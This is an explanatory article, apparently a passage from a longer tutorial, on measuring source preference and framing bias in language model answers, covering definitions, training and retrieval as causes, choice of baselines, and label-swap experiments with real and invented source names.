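# Measuring Source Preferences and Framing Bias in Language Model Outputs

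## What source preference and framing bias are

A language model's answer can be one-sided even when every sentence in it is true. It can rely on one kind of source, present one point of view, or recommend one kind of solution. When the same slant appears across many answers, researchers treat it as a possible bias and try to measure it.

Suppose the owner of a firm with thirty employees asks a model how to reduce staff turnover, and mentions that people dislike having to get every shift swap approved a week ahead. The model could give any of three answers without making a factual error. The first summarises six studies from management journals and leaves out the trade associations, unions and experienced managers who have written about keeping staff in small firms. The second tells the owner to improve the health insurance and pay into a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, though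 the question named no country and the firm may be in Portugal. The third proposes an engagement survey, a mentoring scheme and software to track both, when the owner could simply drop the rule about shift swaps.

The reliance on journals may be a source preference. The American pension plan may be a framing bias that researchers call a Western default, and the extra scheme may be one they call an addition bias. These are only possibilities, because one answer is very little evidence about the model that wrote it.

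### Source preference

Source preference is a consistent tendency to select, believe or cite material from some sources over others when the material is equally good for the purpose. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines it for agents, meaning models that search and choose on a user's behalf. An agent looking for a hotel has a source preference if it favours rooms from Booking.com over rooms from Expedia that meet the request equally well. "Preference" here describes a pattern of choices and does not imply any wish or loyalty in the model.

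The condition about equal quality matters most. A model that cites a medical journal over an anonymous blog on drug doses may be responding to quality, and nobody should want to train that out of it. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, control for quality by giving a model two news stories with the same content under different outlets' names. They take no position on whether the preferences they find are undesirable, and some look sensible: models picked a medical journal far more readily for a medical paper than for one on computer vision. The turnover question is harder because a journal article and a manager's account of running a small firm are useful for different things. Someone has to decide what equal treatment would mean before measuring any departure from it.

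### Framing bias

The idea of framing comes from the study of news and politics. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) reduced a scattered literature to two operations, selection and salience. Selection is choosing which parts of a subject to include in a text. Salience is how much the text makes those parts stand out, so that an audience notices them, finds meaning in them or remembers them. Writers can make a point more salient by placing it early, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. They can use a frame for up to four purposes: to define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, American news used the Cold War frame to present certain foreign civil wars as problems, name communist rebels as the cause, condemn their aggression as atheistic and recommend American support for the other side.

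An answer about staff turnover can do each of the four jobs in different ways. It can define the problem as the cost of replacing people or as the misery of the people who leave. It can attribute turnover to pay, managers or rules, treat leaving as disloyal or reasonable, and suggest adding a programme or removing a rule. Each choice leaves something out, and Entman thought the omissions might matter as much as what a text includes. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, a 2025 study, applies this account to machine-written text. It examined headlines that five language models produced, on the reasoning that a headline is short and so concentrates the framing.

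Every text frames its subject, since no three-hundred-word answer can cover everything that bears on turnover. Framing bias is a consistent tendency in generated text to select or stress some aspects, values or stances over others, so the presence of a frame is not enough to show it. Source preference and framing bias overlap, because Entman counts a text's sources of information among the things that carry its frame, and an answer built only from journals will tend to present the problem as journals do. They still need different tests, because a researcher can study source preference by changing only the name on a document, whereas framing bias lies in the wording.

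### Two meanings of "framing effect"

Psychologists use "framing" in a different sense, to mean equivalent descriptions that reverse a choice. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when the same programme was described as resulting in 400 deaths. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Chinese news headlines, cites both this sense and the one based on selection and salience. Research on language models uses both, so a paper with "framing" in its title may be about either.

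In one sense of framing bias, the framing is in the text the model writes. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had models summarise news interviews and product reviews, then used another model to label each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed in about a fifth of cases. This figure includes changes in every direction, so it doesn't by itself show a consistent leaning. With the interviews, changes went both ways. In 7 to 9 percent of summaries a neutral interview became negative, and in 9 to 13 percent a negative one became neutral. With the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which is closer to a consistent tendency, although the data may have held more positive reviews. Tone is also only a small part of what Entman meant by framing, since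 a summary can keep the tone of its original but leave out the cause of the problem.

In the other meaning, the question's framing changes the model's answer. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) uses realistic requests, such as one from a person who wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed. The right legal category is "courts". A model can correctly answer "yes" to "Is this a courts question?" and then, about the same facts, also answer "yes" to "This is not a courts question, correct?" Across nine open models, accuracy on neutral multiple-choice questions was 55 to 62 percent. It rose to roughly 70 to 90 percent when the question named the right option, and mostly fell when it named a wrong one. No model got every yes/no version of even one case right. This striking result deserves less weight because average accuracy on those items was only 52 to 61 percent,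 not far above guessing, and each case came in more than fifty versions.

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, bring this second meaning to social stereotypes. "Men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" express much the same stereotype, yet a model may reject one and go along with the other. They define framing disparity as a difference between two bias scores,

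FD = Bias(P⁺) − Bias(P⁻),

where P⁺ is a set of favourably worded prompts and P⁻ the unfavourably worded counterparts. On a benchmark where the scenario withholds the facts and the right answer is "unknown", the eight models they tested showed on average twice as much bias under the unfavourable wording.

Sensitivity to wording and framing bias are different properties, and a model can have either without the other. A model that assumes an American workplace however the owner phrases the question has a strong framing bias but isn't sensitive to wording, while one whose advice changes with each rewording may have no leaning on average. A good score on *Framing QA* is therefore not evidence about whether a model's prose leans. Sensitivity to wording still matters when measuring framing bias, because a leaning found with a single prompt may be due to that prompt's wording.

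### Where a leaning can enter

Models acquire some leanings during training. A model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and what appears often in that text, or is described with respect, shapes what the model later writes. Developers then apply preference training, in which people or other models pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. Developers often use these comparisons to train a separate reward model that scores answers, then train the main model to produce answers that score highly. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the main model on the compared pairs without a separate reward model.

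A reward model is usually built from an ordinary language model and can inherit its leanings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons. When the models scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". The researchers found that the underlying models' word probabilities showed a matching split between words about relationships and words about individual achievement before any preference training.

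Preference training can also create an unintended source preference. Song and colleagues invented pairs of online shops and trained three models on 5,000 comparisons in which the choice marked as better was always the product that better met the request. When the better product carried a particular shop's name 80 percent of the time, the trained models picked that shop in 70 to 75 percent of tests between equally good products. When it carried the name half the time, they picked the shop in close to 50 percent of tests. The models had learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut, though no comparison had rewarded the name itself. Models might learn to favor particular journals or practitioners in the same way.

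Other leanings enter while the system is answering. Many systems use retrieval: they send queries to a search engine or a document store, and the model writes its answer from the text they get back. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about American home internet through the programming interfaces of ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT's model turned each question into about four search queries, and 28 percent of those queries contained a brand that the user had not named. It consulted 26 pages on average and cited three, and every page it cited came from its own search results. If the queries for the turnover question all contain the word "study", the managers' accounts may be excluded before the model has compared anything. The slant of the retrieved documents can also pass into the answer. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*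 (2026) models this relation as a straight line, fitted separately for each language model.

A source can be missing from a model's citations for reasons unrelated to the model's preferences. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that regularly appeared in ordinary Google search results, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*. All 21 had blocked Google's AI crawler. Anyone who looked only at Gemini's citations could have mistaken their absence for a strong source preference.

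The model then selects among the results, and their order can affect its choice as well as the source names. Chen and Koudas showed models the same eight sources in eight different orders. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60 percent of answers when it was listed first and 43 percent when it was listed last, while Gemini's model cited it about equally often regardless of position. A source that tends to be listed first will look preferred even if its name has no effect.

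A system also selects which pages to cite. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) reviews evidence of a wide gap, which varies by model, between the pages a system appears to visit and the pages it cites. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) treats citation and influence separately, because a cited page may not have shaped the answer. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points out that a system may not search at all, or may name a company from its training alone. In the home-internet data, for 46 percent of ChatGPT's mentions of brands that were not in the question, none of the cited pages named the brand.

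The last step is wording the answer. The same documents can support an answer that opens with a verdict or one that describes a disagreement. Grossman and colleagues asked Google Search and Gemini debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat eating to slow global warming. A third of the AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, opened with a yes or no answer, compared with about 6 percent of Gemini's replies. The two systems also drew on different pages, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

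Researchers often need to label thousands of answers for stance, tone or quality, and many use an automated judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's output. The judge has had the same kinds of training, so it can be biased too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models and automated judges on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39 percent of comparisons. A judge biased toward jargon may rate the journal-based answer on turnover above a plain one for its jargon alone, so researchers need to measure and correct the judge's errors as well.

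### Why the measurement needs many answers

A model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice. Chen and Koudas ran their questions through ChatGPT twice on the same day and found that, of all the pages cited in either run, only 15 percent appeared in both. Grossman and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for 100 queries and found an overlap of 78 percent for ordinary Google results, 66 percent for AI Overviews and 46 percent for Gemini.

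A single answer that cites only journals could be due to chance. Whether such answers are evidence of a source preference depends on how many there are and how often a fair model would give them. Suppose a fair model would cite only journals in half of its answers about turnover. One journal-only answer would then be no evidence of a preference, but ten independent answers in a row would all cite only journals only about once in a thousand tries. If the fair share were nine in ten, the same run of ten would occur about a third of the time.

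Repeating one question also has limits, since it can reveal a leaning only on that question in that phrasing. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of that year's Swedish election, put 107 political propositions to models through several prompt templates. It counts a model as having a "clear tendency" on a proposition when at least half of the responses to neutrally framed prompts fall into the same one of six categories (five kinds of response and a refusal). The total includes refusals because declining to answer is also a behavior. The 50% threshold is a convention, and the study does not present it as a statistical test.

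### Who is affected

Readers are affected because they see only what the system has selected. The owner of the small firm gets a narrower set of options than the evidence supports and cannot easily notice this. Measuring outputs alone cannot show how far this changes what people think or do, because, as Entman warned, a frame found in a text may not influence its audience. AI answers nonetheless have a large reach. Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview above the results for 51.5 percent of a representative set of real search queries.

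Source preferences also affect the sources themselves. A hotel site, journal or trade association loses visitors and sales when models pass over it, even if its material is as good as its rivals'. Song and colleagues add that if models' selections feed back into training data, existing preferences could grow stronger and visibility could concentrate on the sources that already have it. Khan and colleagues expect organisations to manage how their names appear in training data, and impostors to imitate the names that models favour.

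## Defining the skew and choosing a baseline

Someone who has read a few dozen answers about staff turnover might complain that the model favours academic over practitioner sources. Measuring this requires deciding who qualifies as a practitioner, what to count, and how many academic citations would have been the right number. These decisions come before any data, and they can make the same answers look badly skewed or almost fair.

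### From a worry to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level framework from the social sciences. The background concept is the loose collection of meanings that people attach to an idea. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the idea to what an observer can see. Measurement instruments, such as a guide for human labellers, a classifier or a scoring rule, turn those observations into numbers. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

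The running example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every way of demeaning it. To systematize it, researchers choose particular groups and list patterns of language, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The count of each pattern in an output is an indicator, and the sum of the counts is the score. Researchers decide who will do the counting only after they have defined the indicators and the score.

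Keeping the definition separate from the instrument helps because people can object to either one. A disabled reader might object that the definition's list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", while a programmer might find a bug in the instrument that drops one count from the total. Wallach and colleagues think that machine-learning researchers often skip the definition. Two widely used stereotype benchmarks left crowdworkers to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

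At the background level, the complaint about sources covers several grievances, such as that models ignore hands-on experience or that journals get all the visibility. A systematized version might be that academic sources make up a larger share of the sources an answer cites for its advice on managing staff than of a stated reference set. The instrument would be a labelling guide, people or an automated judge to apply it, and a rule for combining the labels. The measurement might be that 70 percent of the cited sources are academic.

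The definition must also specify a population, the set of outputs that the number describes. Wallach and colleagues tie this choice to the purpose of the measurement. Someone who wants to know what ordinary users see should sample ordinary use, while someone building safeguards may want outputs that hostile users provoked. A figure of 70 percent for questions from small-business owners wouldn't apply to questions from doctoral students, who may want only journals.

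### What counts as a practitioner source

In *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews*, Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä (2017) wanted software engineering literature reviews to include writing by working engineers as well as journal articles. They sort "grey literature", which is writing published outside formal channels, by how well a reader can establish the author's expertise and by outlet control, the degree to which someone edits or moderates the content by explicit criteria. Government reports and white papers go in the top tier, news articles and question-and-answer sites in the middle, and blogs and tweets at the bottom.

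Grey literature is not the same as practitioner writing, because universities put out technical reports and preprints, and managers sometimes publish in journals. Schemes also differ on where books belong. Garousi and colleagues put them in the grey literature, but also reprint a second scheme that puts them with journals in the "white" literature. If a model cites many management books, the choice of scheme could greatly change the share of its citations counted as academic.

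Sources are hard to classify when a practitioner writes in an academic journal. If a hospital's head of personnel publishes a peer-reviewed article on why nurses leave, it is a practitioner source by author but an academic source by outlet. A professor's blog post has an academic author but a non-academic outlet. The author matters more if the concern is that answers draw too little on the experience of people who run organisations, while the outlet matters more if the concern is that trade magazines lose readers. A labeller who records both can calculate either share later with little extra work.

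Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, propose a format for writing such definitions. Their "concept spec" consists of sentence templates with slots. Each slot has a list of possible values, with rules or examples that show what counts. A template for this case could be "the answer supports a CLAIM with a document by an AUTHOR in an OUTLET". Under OUTLET, the value "academic" might cover journals and conferences that send submissions to outside reviewers. It could include articles by practitioners and exclude preprints and university-owned magazines such as *Harvard Business Review*.

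Such definitions are easy to get wrong. Agarwal and colleagues had an expert score three specs for hateful rhetoric, two from a language model and one that the researchers compiled by hand from published work. All three got 1 out of 5 for clarity, though only one expert scored each concept, so the scores deserve little weight. The faults that the experts found included slots whose values did not match their descriptions and circular definitions. A labelling guide that defines an academic source as "a source from academia" is also circular.

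The definition must also fix the unit of counting. An answer might cite seven journal articles, all for the claim that low pay drives people out, and three practitioner sources, each for a different piece of advice. That answer is 70 percent academic by citation and 25 percent academic by claim, and if each answer gets a single label, it is mixed. Citations are the easiest unit to count, but long strings of references can then dominate the result. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared the references that researchers and language models choose, gave each paper one observation per type of citation so that papers with many references would not dominate. For advice, the claim is probably the better unit because readers act on claims, but someone has to divide each answer into claims first.

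### Four baselines

A skew is a departure from a reference value, so researchers need that value before they can call a share of 70 percent a skew. They can take it from at least four places.

The simplest baseline is equal treatment of equal content. In the matched pairs that Khan and colleagues use, a model that decides on content alone should pick each name 50 percent of the time. This baseline assumes that the name carries no legitimate information once the content is the same, and it requires items that really are equal. Song and colleagues, who work with real search results, treat two items as equal when an automated judge that cannot see the source finds that they meet the same requirements. But two hotels can both meet every listed requirement and still differ in ways a traveller would care about.

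A second baseline is the pool of sources that the model had to choose from. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, worked this out for political searches on Twitter. They gave each tweet a score s for how far it leaned towards one of the two main US parties. Input bias is the average score of all n tweets that match a query,

IB = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

which is the leaning that a user would see, on average, in a random selection of them. Output bias, OB, is the leaning of the ranked list that the user actually gets, with more weight on the top. In a list of five, the first result carries 46 percent of the weight and the fifth carries 4 percent. Ranking bias is the difference,

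RB = OB − IB.

For 25 queries in December 2015, during a week with two presidential debates, the matching tweets leaned Democratic on average. Twitter's ranking shifted that leaning and sometimes reversed it.

Using the pool as a baseline assumes that the pool is a fair starting point and that every document in it is equally worth citing. Neither assumption is safe when a model writes its own search queries, because if its queries exclude managers' accounts, it still looks neutral as long as it cites the remaining documents in proportion. A wider pool avoids this problem but includes documents the model may never have had access to. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) uses the published literature as its pool, of which typically 50 to 55 percent is free to read, depending on the field. Of the ten models' citations that the audit could confirm as real, between 77 and 92 percent were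 free to read. The higher share could reflect a preference for free articles or simply what was available as training text.

Using human experts' choices as the baseline involves a judgement about which documents deserve citing. Liu and colleagues removed the citation sentences from 1,746 conference papers on language processing and had six models fill each gap with the same number of real papers, so that the models' choices could be compared with the researchers'. The models picked papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the researchers' picks. But the researchers often cited people close to them in the co-author network, especially when they wanted support, while the models cited people further away. Training a model to match the researchers might therefore reduce its preference for famous papers but teach it to favour an author's own circle.

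An expert baseline must also compare citations that serve the same purpose. In Liu and colleagues' data, papers that researchers cited to dispute or contrast them had 322 citations on average, while those cited as background had 670. A model that wrote more background sentences would therefore look biased towards highly cited papers even if, for each purpose, it chose papers exactly as people do. The baseline also depends on which experts are asked. *Evidence Based Practice The Basic Principles* (2015) cites a survey of 950 American human resources practitioners whose beliefs about what works differed widely from the research. Reading lists from those practitioners and from professors of management would probably give two different baselines.

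The fourth baseline is evidential quality, under which the right share of academic sources is the one that gives the best evidence. *Diversifying Evidence in Evidence-Based Management* describes an approach that treats evidence as a relation between a piece of information, a claim and a method. A manager's account of why four people quit may be good evidence about that firm and weak evidence about small firms in general, so someone has to appraise each source against the claim it supports. This baseline comes closest to what a reader needs, but it takes a lot of work to apply and is easy to rig. If the appraisal form gives points for peer review, journal articles gain an advantage before anyone has read them.

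### An invented example

In this invented example, an auditor collects a model's answers to several hundred management questions and finds that 70 percent of the citations are academic. Academic pages made up 65 percent of the model's search results. Experienced advisers given the same questions drew up reading lists that were 40 percent academic. In a separate test with pairs of documents matched for content, the model picked the academic one 52 percent of the time.

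| Baseline | Reference value | Model | Skew towards academic sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of equal content | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
| Retrieved pool | 65% | 70% | 5 points |
| Experts' lists | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Evidential quality | Not known without an appraisal of each source | 70% | Not known |

The three skews are consistent. The subtraction that Kulshrestha and colleagues use shows that the pool was already 25 points more academic than the experts' lists, and that the model's selection added the other 5 of the 30 points. The 2 points can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other figures because they measure something different, the rate of choosing within pairs. They may also be due to chance, since the margin of error with 1,000 independent comparisons is about 3 points either way. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 2,400 comparisons.

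If these results were real, retraining the model to ignore journal names would achieve little, because the names hardly affect its choices. Most of the gap between the model and the experts arises in the search, so the auditor should first check the queries and the search engine's coverage. The gap needs fixing only if the advisers' 40 percent is better than the model's 70, and the figures don't show whether it is.

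### When a preference is a fault

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, offer a precise way to state the disagreement. They separate morally arbitrary factors, which should make no difference to who receives a benefit or a harm, from morally decisive factors, which can justify a difference. A system h is fair when

Fʰ(· | s, d) = Fʰ(· | s′, d)

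for every level d of the decisive factors and any two groups s and s′ that differ only in arbitrary ones. Fʰ is the distribution of benefit or harm that the system produces. In words, people who are alike in what matters should have the same prospects. The framework is about people, but it fits documents if the benefit is a citation, s is the type of source and d is how good the document is for the purpose. The argument over source preference is then about what belongs in d, and in particular whether a source's reputation does.

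There is a good case for including it. A text often does not show whether its data are real or whether anyone checked them, and publication in a journal with strict review is some evidence that they are real and were checked. Khan and colleagues concede that source preferences could help users find high-quality sources. *Evidence Based Practice The Basic Principles* goes further, concluding that most practitioners put too much trust in personal judgement and experience.

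On the other hand, a source can keep its reputation after its quality declines. Khan and colleagues warn of "reputational inertia", in which models amplify a source's existing standing and make it harder for users to discover others. A preference for a source can also outweigh the merits of the item itself. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which the item from a disfavoured source met one more requirement than the item from a favoured one. When an agent picked only one of the two, it picked the worse item about two-thirds of the time.

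Some useful knowledge never reaches a journal. Garousi and colleagues describe a review of when to automate software tests that would have missed much of the test engineers' expertise without grey literature. They also cite a medical paper that based 75 to 85 percent of its results on such material. Their guidelines list seven questions about whether to include it, and a single "yes" counts in its favour. Two of the questions are whether context matters to the subject and whether the formal literature is scarce, weak or divided on how to measure outcomes. Context clearly matters to turnover in a firm of thirty people, but there may be little practitioner writing to include on a mature academic topic such as the mathematics of formal methods.

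CEBMa, a centre for evidence-based management, takes a middle position in *What are common misconceptions about EBMgt?* It holds that no source of evidence is inherently more valid than any other, and that practitioners' judgement can be important if an appraisal finds it trustworthy and relevant. The same test should apply to journal articles, because a trustworthy article can still be irrelevant to, for example, a small firm in Portugal.

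Reputation is most useful when a document leaves out something that matters, and it should count for less when the reader can check that information directly. Song and colleagues saw agents infer a low price from a retailer's name when the listing gave no price, which is a reasonable guess if the retailer is cheap. When the researchers added the same price to both listings, the preference weakened in all five models but did not disappear in any. The remaining preference is harder to defend on the basis of price.

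The intended use usually determines which baseline fits. A marketplace that owes its sellers equal treatment should use matched content, because a seller with an equally good product has a fair complaint whatever experts would have chosen. An engineer who wants to know which component to repair needs the pool. A company that uses a model in place of a research librarian can compare it with librarians. The owner of the small firm will act on the advice, so the right standard is evidential quality, and lists from experts who know firms of that size are a substitute that is easier to obtain. In the invented example, the marketplace would find almost nothing wrong with the model, while the owner might have good reason to complain.

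Auditors should write down their choice of baseline before seeing any results. If one baseline gives a skew of 2 points and another gives 30, an auditor who chooses afterwards can pick the figure that supports the conclusion they want, and a reader who sees only the words "skewed towards academic sources" cannot tell which figure was used.

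## Testing source preference with the content held equal

In the invented audit of management answers, the model picked the academic document 52 percent of the time when the documents were matched. Researchers get such figures from a label swap, which keeps a text fixed and changes only the name of its source. If the model's choices follow the name from one text to another, the name is influencing them.

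### How to run a label swap

To test whether a model prefers an academic journal to a trade magazine, an auditor needs two articles that give the same advice in different words, since two outlets would rarely print identical text. For each of 25 pairs of news articles, Khan and colleagues had a language model write about a single event until they had two distinct versions. For research papers, they had ChatGPT paraphrase the title and abstract of a recent preprint twice. Pairing one paraphrase with the original could have introduced another bias, because models often prefer machine-written text. For products, they used a single description, since several shops may well carry the same one.

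Two articles with the same advice can still differ slightly in quality. Many models also have a position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. The auditor can use four versions of the prompt to separate both effects from the effect of the name. Each of the last three columns below shows what a model would pick if only one factor affected its choice.

| First item | Second item | Only the name matters | Only position matters | Only the text matters |
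|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1, journal | Text 2, magazine | Journal | Journal | Journal |
| Text 2, magazine | Text 1, journal | Journal | Magazine | Journal |
| Text 2, journal | Text 1, magazine | Journal | Journal | Magazine |
| Text 1, magazine | Text 2, journal | Journal | Magazine | Magazine |
| Journal's share | | 100% | 50% | 50% |

With only the top two rows, a model that favours journals would give the same result as one that favours Text 1. With only the first and third rows, it would give the same result as a model that favours the first item, because the journal always comes first in those rows.

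The order of the options and the letters or numbers that label them can both affect the answer. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found both biases in GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Telling the models that the order and labels were random did not reduce either bias, so the auditor has to vary both in the prompts.

Showing both orders keeps position bias from favouring either source, but the bias can still hide a preference. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, give the example of a model that takes the first item 80 percent of the time. In the other 20 percent it picks AI-written text nine times out of ten. Since the AI-written text comes first in half of the prompts, its overall share is

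0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58,

which looks like a mild preference of 58 percent when the preference without position bias could be as high as 90. In their own product test, one Llama model took the first item 73 percent of the time. Auditors should therefore report how often the model picked the first item alongside the result for sources.

The model must then choose between the two items. For news, Khan and colleagues asked the model to act as an experienced editor and choose which article to publish based on journalistic standards. For research, they asked which paper better suited a university seminar. These criteria are part of what the test measures, so the auditor should use the request that real users would make.

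To turn the choices into a ranking, Khan and colleagues calculate a preference percentage for each source s:

P(s) = (comparisons that s won) / (comparisons that included s).

This simple share is enough because every source was compared with every other source equally often. But it depends on the other sources on the list, so a journal's percentage will rise if the auditor adds weaker journals.

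### Results with real names

Khan and colleagues tested twelve models, most of them small, from six providers on news outlets, 50 journals and conferences, and 70 shopping platforms. The researchers compared the strength of the models' preferences using the standard deviation of the preference percentages. This is zero if every source wins half of its comparisons, and about 29 points if the model always follows one strict order of names.

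For GPT-4.1-Mini, the figure was 18 points with American political news outlets, 14 with research venues and 18 with shops. For Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, it was 11, 6 and 0. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and those with strong preferences ranked the sources similarly. An auditor who compares two large models' choices may therefore find agreement only because the models share a preference.

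The topic of the text made a large difference. *The New England Journal of Medicine* won 96 percent of its comparisons when the papers were about health and medicine but only 19 percent when they were about computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97 percent for electronics and 51 percent for groceries. Exceptions included *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, which ranked above a specialist translation workshop for papers on computational linguistics. A general ranking of journals would therefore be a poor guide to which sources a model favours for advice on staff turnover, so the auditor needs texts on that subject.

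The form of a source's name can also affect how often a model picks it. GPT-4.1-Nano picked the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 percent of the time under its ordinary name, but 53 percent under its handle on X. A result near 50 percent can therefore mean that the model did not connect the label with the source.

In their study of real news, Khan and colleagues used 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects reports of the same event from outlets on the left, centre and right. The model had to pick one of three articles. Because the articles differed in content as well as source, the researchers repeated the test with the outlets' names hidden, shown, swapped between articles from different political sides, and shown with an instruction not to favour any outlet.

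The baseline for the content is what models choose when outlet names are hidden. Models already picked right-leaning articles less often without the names, and showing the names widened the gap. When right-leaning articles carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets, models picked them more often. The instruction did little to reduce the preference and sometimes increased it. Most of the larger models showed this pattern, while several small ones picked much the same articles regardless of the labels.

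Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, used AllSides for a task closer to ordinary search. They gave five models 1,340 questions about events of 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article, and asked for an answer with citations. The model could cite either article or both. Their citation preference index is

CPI = (L − R) / (L + R) × 100,

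where L and R are the numbers of citations to left-leaning and right-leaning articles. The scores ran from 5.0 to 10.6. Even the highest means only that about 55 percent of the citations went to left-leaning articles, so this is a much milder lean than the percentages for medical journals might suggest. Six ordinary retrieval methods, which rank documents by how well they match the question, scored between −3 and 2 on the same articles.

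Removing the outlets' names greatly reduced the lean. Swapping the names shifted it by about the same amount again, towards the articles that now carried left-leaning names. The models also had trouble recognising an article's politics from its text. GPT-4o classified 64 percent of articles correctly from the text alone, compared with about 50 percent for guessing and almost 100 percent from the outlet's name alone.

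These experiments are strong evidence that outlet names cause most of the lean in citations, but they do not show that the models favour outlets for their politics. An outlet's name is also associated with a reputation for accuracy, so swapping labels changes both the political association and the reputation. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with similar reputations.

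### Results with invented sources

Invented source names avoid that problem because they have no history. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of fact tables about fictional people, buildings, companies and other things. The two tables in each pair disagreed on a single detail, and each was attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private person. Nothing in the tables or the models' training could settle the disagreement, so any consistent effect of the labels had to come from the kind of source.

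The researchers did not count choices. They read off the probability that the model gave to each answer, and scaled the two so that they added up to one. Their source preference score is

SP = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources),

where A is the answer that the first source supports.

In one of their prompts, two tables give different birth dates for a fictional Sarah Kim. The probabilities below are invented. Without sources, a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 0.60, perhaps because that table comes first. When the researchers attribute the 1986 table to a civil registry and the other to a social media user, the probability rises to 0.75, so SP is 0.15. With the tables in the reverse order, the probability of the 1986 date rises from 0.35 to 0.48, so SP is 0.13. The average is 0.14, or 14 percentage points in favour of the registry.

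In the second order, the model still favours the social media user's date, with a probability of 0.52. SP measures how far the labels move the answer, not which answer the model favours. Subtracting the probability without sources removes the model's usual lean towards a position or a date, but a strong position bias can still leave the labels little room to move the answer. Across the 13 models, those with more position bias tended to show weaker source preferences (a correlation of −0.4), which suggests that the scores somewhat underestimate source preferences.

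Overall, the models preferred government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals, whether private persons or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the option letters to numbers, reworded the instruction or made the sources less prominent, although the order changed for some models.

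All the models also leaned towards newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. To check whether the models were just responding to a big number, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared.

Most models slightly favoured a person with an academic title, such as "Prof. Evan Mason", over one without, such as "Mr. Jared Baker". This result is the most relevant of these to the complaint that models favour academic sources over practitioners, but it is weak evidence because the effect was small and a professor has no special authority on a stranger's birth date. A title might have a larger effect in a disagreement about management, where expertise is relevant.

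Repetition could overturn the source ranking. When the prompt contained a government table and two identical tables from one social media user, all 13 models moved to the user's version, by 30 points on average. With two tables from two different users, the shift was 34 points. When a single table carried both users' names, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government. The number of times the text appeared therefore mattered far more than the number of sources behind it. In any system that retrieves web pages, copies of one false claim can outweigh a better source. Auditors could also mistake this effect for a source preference if one source's material appears more often in the prompt.

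Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect by fine-tuning (further training) a small model, Gemma-3-4B. They gave it prompts with a repeated table and trained it to match the probabilities the original model gave without the repetition. A smaller part of the training kept its answers to ordinary prompts close to the original model's. The sources in training were newspapers and private persons. They tested the model on governments and social media users, with a prompt that also told it to consider credibility.

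When a government source conflicted with an unattributed table, repeating the table shifted the original model's preference by 46 points and the fine-tuned model's by less than 10, a reduction of 79 percent. Without repetition, the preference for the government source fell from 30 points to 21 after fine-tuning. The method therefore removes most of the effect of repetition but leaves most of the source preference in place.

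### Stated and revealed preference

Asking the model which source it prefers would take much less work, but it would measure the model's stated preference, not the revealed preference shown by its choices in a task. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2023) measures stated preference. The researchers instructed nine models to rate more than 7,000 news websites and checked the accuracy of the ratings against other evaluations.

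Schuster and colleagues measured both kinds of preference in the same models. To measure stated preference, they showed each model two source names without any tables and asked, for instance, which source it would rate higher for credibility. They used 20 wordings and presented the names in both orders. Testing 15 source contrasts on each of 13 models gave them 195 cases to compare.

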